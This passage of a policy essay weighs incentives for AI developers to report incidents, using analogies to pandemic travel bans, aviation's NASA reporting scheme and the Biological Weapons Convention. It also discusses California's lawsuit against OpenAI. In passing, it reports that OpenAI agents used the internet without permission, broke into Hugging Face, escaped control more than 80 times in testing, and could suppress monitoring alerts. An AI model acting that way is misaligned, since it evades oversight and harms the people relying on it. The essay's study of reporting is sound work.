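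The bans broke an old bargain, described in *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening*, in which countries give early notice of outbreaks and other countries in return limit the damage to travel and trade. The International Health Regulations require governments to give WHO their reasons for restrictions that go beyond its advice, but set no penalty for ignoring the rule.

Reporting causes a loss only if silence would have prevented it. Hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the SARS outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*, but many of those guests were avoiding the disease and would have stayed away however they learned of it. If South Africa had stayed silent, the bans would probably have come only days or weeks later, since Hong Kong had also found the variant. Still, a government deciding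 whether to report may remember the bans more clearly than this reasoning.

The closest AI equivalent would be a foreign government barring a model from its market the day after the developer reported a failure. The developer's own government might also restrict exports of the model. Publicly traded companies would also worry about their share price. A 1% fall at a company worth $3 trillion is a paper loss of $30 billion, far more than any likely fine. Governments could reduce the first two fears by agreeing never to treat a reported incident more harshly than the same incident discovered by someone else. Any country that restricted a model after a report should also have to publish its reasons and an end date for the restriction.

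### What caused California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits are a more immediate worry. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. In the suit, he does not object to OpenAI's reports. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

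Staying silent would probably not have prevented a suit against OpenAI, because Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to the company. Officials also moved quickly once they knew the agents were OpenAI's. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve all related material.

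However, OpenAI's disclosures gave Bonta some of his evidence. The company told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta had served an investigative subpoena in October, so OpenAI may not have volunteered all of this. He also cites OpenAI's published finding that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Cautious lawyers might now advise other developers to track their failures less carefully.

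That advice would be risky too, because Bonta also complains of OpenAI's "lack of transparency". He wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which comes to $400,000 if the court counts 80 violations by each of the two named defendants. The case could cost OpenAI more than that, because the state could count violations differently and also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

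### Limited immunity for pilots

American aviation has spent 50 years making reporting easier. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, began a voluntary reporting scheme in 1975. An investigation of a 1974 airline crash had found that people in aviation were not sharing what they knew, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. NASA has run the scheme for nearly all of that time as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

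The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out two protections, the first of which covers the report itself. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send their reports to NASA, which removes anything that could identify them. NASA returns the strip of the form that has the reporter's name as a time-stamped receipt and keeps no copy. The FAA promises not to ask for the reports or use them to punish anyone, and says NASA has never breached confidentiality.

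The second protection covers the mistake itself. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record it, but will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
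- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA tells people not to send it reports of either, and it passes any it receives to the authorities with the names attached.

The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. AOPA, a pilots' association, says pilots often file to qualify for the waiver, so self-interest evidently motivates reporting. The total doesn't show what share of all mistakes pilots report, because nobody can count the unreported ones.

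These conditions give a fairly sensible result when applied to OpenAI. One of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May, so the 10 days would have run out in early June. The words "should have" are worth copying, because otherwise a company could gain time by not reading its own alerts. An early report of that escape could have earned protection. A report of the break-in at Hugging Face would not have, since the break-in harmed another company and was more like an accident than a near miss. OpenAI would therefore have had the strongest reason to report while a warning could still have helped.

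The five-year condition would work badly because a large developer might soon have one violation on its record and then lose most of its reason to report for five years. It would be better to withdraw protection when the same failure recurs because the company did not fix it.

### Does immunity shield negligence?

GovAI wants governments to try out safe harbours, which are legal promises not to use a company's good-faith report to punish it. One objection is that a careless company could escape the consequences by confessing. This objection is stronger for AI than for aviation because a careless pilot may die in the crash, while an AI executive is unlikely to be among the victims.

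One answer is to give developers only the first of the two protections pilots have. Authorities could not use a company's report as evidence, but they could still punish the company using evidence from a victim, a whistleblower or their own investigation. Bonta could then have sued using Hugging Face's records, but not OpenAI's list of more than 80 failures if the company had reported them under a safe harbour.

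That would have been a real loss, because the list suggests a pattern that one victim's evidence cannot show. In return, other developers might have heard about some of those failures months earlier. The exchange seems worthwhile for near misses, but not for incidents that caused serious harm. Either way, victims should keep their right to compensation, even though companies would still face part of the cost they fear.

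An international body cannot grant this protection, because it has no power over prosecutors. A promise from the White House would not bind California's attorney general either, so American developers would need an act of Congress or matching state laws. A two-year trial could cover near misses and compare the number of reports with the number before it. There are too few developers to measure the effect precisely, but a rise from almost no reports to several dozen would be easy to see.

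### Declarations that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons and relies on the word of its 189 members. Members agreed in 1986 to exchange information every year, and the forms now cover laboratories, defence research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. Shearer, Potter and colleagues note in *BWC confidence-building measures* that members called this promise "politically binding" but disagree about whether it obliges them to take part. No more than half took part in any year before 2021.

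Participation rose from 106 declarations in 2023 to a record 113 in 2024, about 60% of the membership, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). Filing has also become easier, because countries can use an online portal and are encouraged to begin with only the forms they can complete. CBW Events asks whether simpler forms would still be worth reading. It reports broad agreement that even the current declarations are not detailed enough to show whether a country is obeying the treaty.

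No one is responsible for analysing the declarations either. The treaty has a support unit, which members decided in 2022 to expand from three staff to four, but no organisation like the OPCW. Shearer and colleagues found that only 31 of the 104 declarations they counted for 2023 were public, so outsiders can't check most of them. A government therefore runs little risk if it files a false declaration or none at all.

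The Soviet Union exploited the lack of checks on a huge scale. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes a secret programme that ran from 1973 to 1991, employed over 50,000 people and stockpiled anthrax and smallpox. Western governments learned how large it was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992. The yearly declarations began only in 1987, so their weaknesses can't explain how the programme stayed secret for most of that period. But the treaty also had no inspectors, and the main risk of exposure came from insiders.

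Even so, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) credits the treaty with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading widely. A commitment without compliance checks can guide governments that intend to keep it, but it offers little protection against a government that doesn't.

The treaty's members tried to add verification in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the result in 2001. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States objected that inspections could expose companies' secrets and that a cheating country could still hide work at undeclared sites. AI developers could raise the same objections to inspections of their laboratories. The treaty's members were still arguing about verification in August 2026 and will resume talks on 7 December.

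AI inspections could give developers a reason to report incidents even if inspectors read only some of the logs. If an unreported escape left traces in five of a developer's test logs, and inspectors read a random tenth of all the logs, they would have about a 41% chance of reading at least one of the five. In the example at the start of this section, any chance above 30% is enough to make reporting the better choice for the developer. This works only if the developer hands over all its logs, including those that show incidents it would rather hide.

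### Rewards for reporting

Treaties often offer members something in return for joining. Wasil and colleagues point to the OPCW's support for peaceful chemistry and the IAEA's support for nuclear energy. The BWC Implementation Support Unit (2025) says BWC members may get assistance that non-members cannot. An AI body could offer early warnings, technical help and access to other members' reports. Preparing reports is also useful in itself, because it makes ministries that rarely talk to each other find out what is happening in their country.

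A benefit affects the decision to report only if the reporter would lose it by staying silent. In another invented example, six developers each report two incidents a year, and each report gives every other developer a 5% chance of avoiding a $20 million failure. Each developer receives ten reports from the others, worth $10 million a year, or $5 million for each report it makes. That would easily cover the cost of reporting a near miss, but not a scandal costing $50 million. A developer that could read the others' reports without contributing would have no reason to pay even the smaller cost.

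Urgent warnings should still go to everyone at risk, just as WHO distributes flu vaccine according to need. The body can reserve detailed reports, analysis and help with testing for contributors.

Companies also worry about what their rivals will do with the information, and about competition law, since regulators can treat exchanges between competitors as collusion. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts, recommends exempting safety information from competition law and creating trusted intermediaries that pass on lessons without naming the company. The exemption would do the public little harm if it excluded prices, customers and release dates. But the exemption would not stop a rival from learning how capable a new model is, so the intermediary would sometimes have to hold back technical details until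 the model was on sale.

### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are the hardest pair to persuade to report. Neither can fine the other, and each would fear that a report might reveal a capability or provide material for propaganda. China would also worry about export controls. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips, so China could not easily tell whether a new restriction was a punishment for reporting.

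*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* cites this mistrust as its reason for avoiding mandatory reporting and penalties. It proposes that developers from both countries review the reports together to ensure fairness. Staff from the two governments' testing institutes would be safer reviewers, because developers would be studying their competitors' failures.

Reporting could start with incidents that have crossed from one country to the other, because governments have more reason to disclose them. The affected country might well trace such an incident, and silence would then look like proof of an attack. If an embarrassing phone call does 1 unit of harm and the quarrel after a discovered cover-up does 10, a 60% chance of discovery gives silence an expected harm of 6, far more than calling. For a failure that stayed inside a Californian laboratory, the chance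 of discovery might be 2%, and the expected harm of silence would be only 0.2, less than that of calling.

The private channel the two governments are developing therefore has a good chance of carrying reports of cross-border accidents. It is unlikely to carry reports of near misses until both sides have seen several reports made without retaliation.

### Voluntary or compulsory?

Starting with voluntary, non-punitive reporting is practical because governments can agree on it soon. Reporters may also be more candid. Participants in The Future Society's meeting warned that compulsory systems can produce poor reports, written only to comply. A voluntary start would also let officials learn which categories and forms work before a law sets them.

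The case against voluntary schemes is that they miss incidents, probably including the worst ones. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare left incidents out and produced data that analysts could not compare. By the same calculation as in the first example, companies may have reason to report minor AI incidents but not serious ones. A minor failure that costs $1 million to report and brings $2 million in benefits is worth reporting even if nobody would ever find out. A disaster might cost $500 million to report and $1 billion if exposed. With the same $5 million benefit and 20% chance of exposure as in the first example, reporting it would have a net cost of $495 million and silence an expected cost of $200 million, so a voluntary scheme could receive hundreds of reports a year and still miss the disaster.

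Dixon and Frase recommend requiring reports of some incidents, accepting voluntary reports of others, and giving the public a way to report too. That is also the best design for AI. Reports of most near misses should be voluntary and protected, while concealing an incident that must be reported should carry a penalty that grows with the company's size. In the disaster example, an extra fine of $1.5 billion would raise the expected cost of silence to $500 million, just enough to make reporting the cheaper choice. The fine would be 5% of revenue for a developer that takes in $30 billion a year, and it could be smaller if concealment were more likely to be detected.

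Countries could still begin with a voluntary pilot like Singapore's, as long as they decide in advance how to judge it. For every serious incident, the body should record whether it heard first from the developer or from someone else. If, after two years, it heard first from outsiders in most cases, governments should require developers to report serious incidents.
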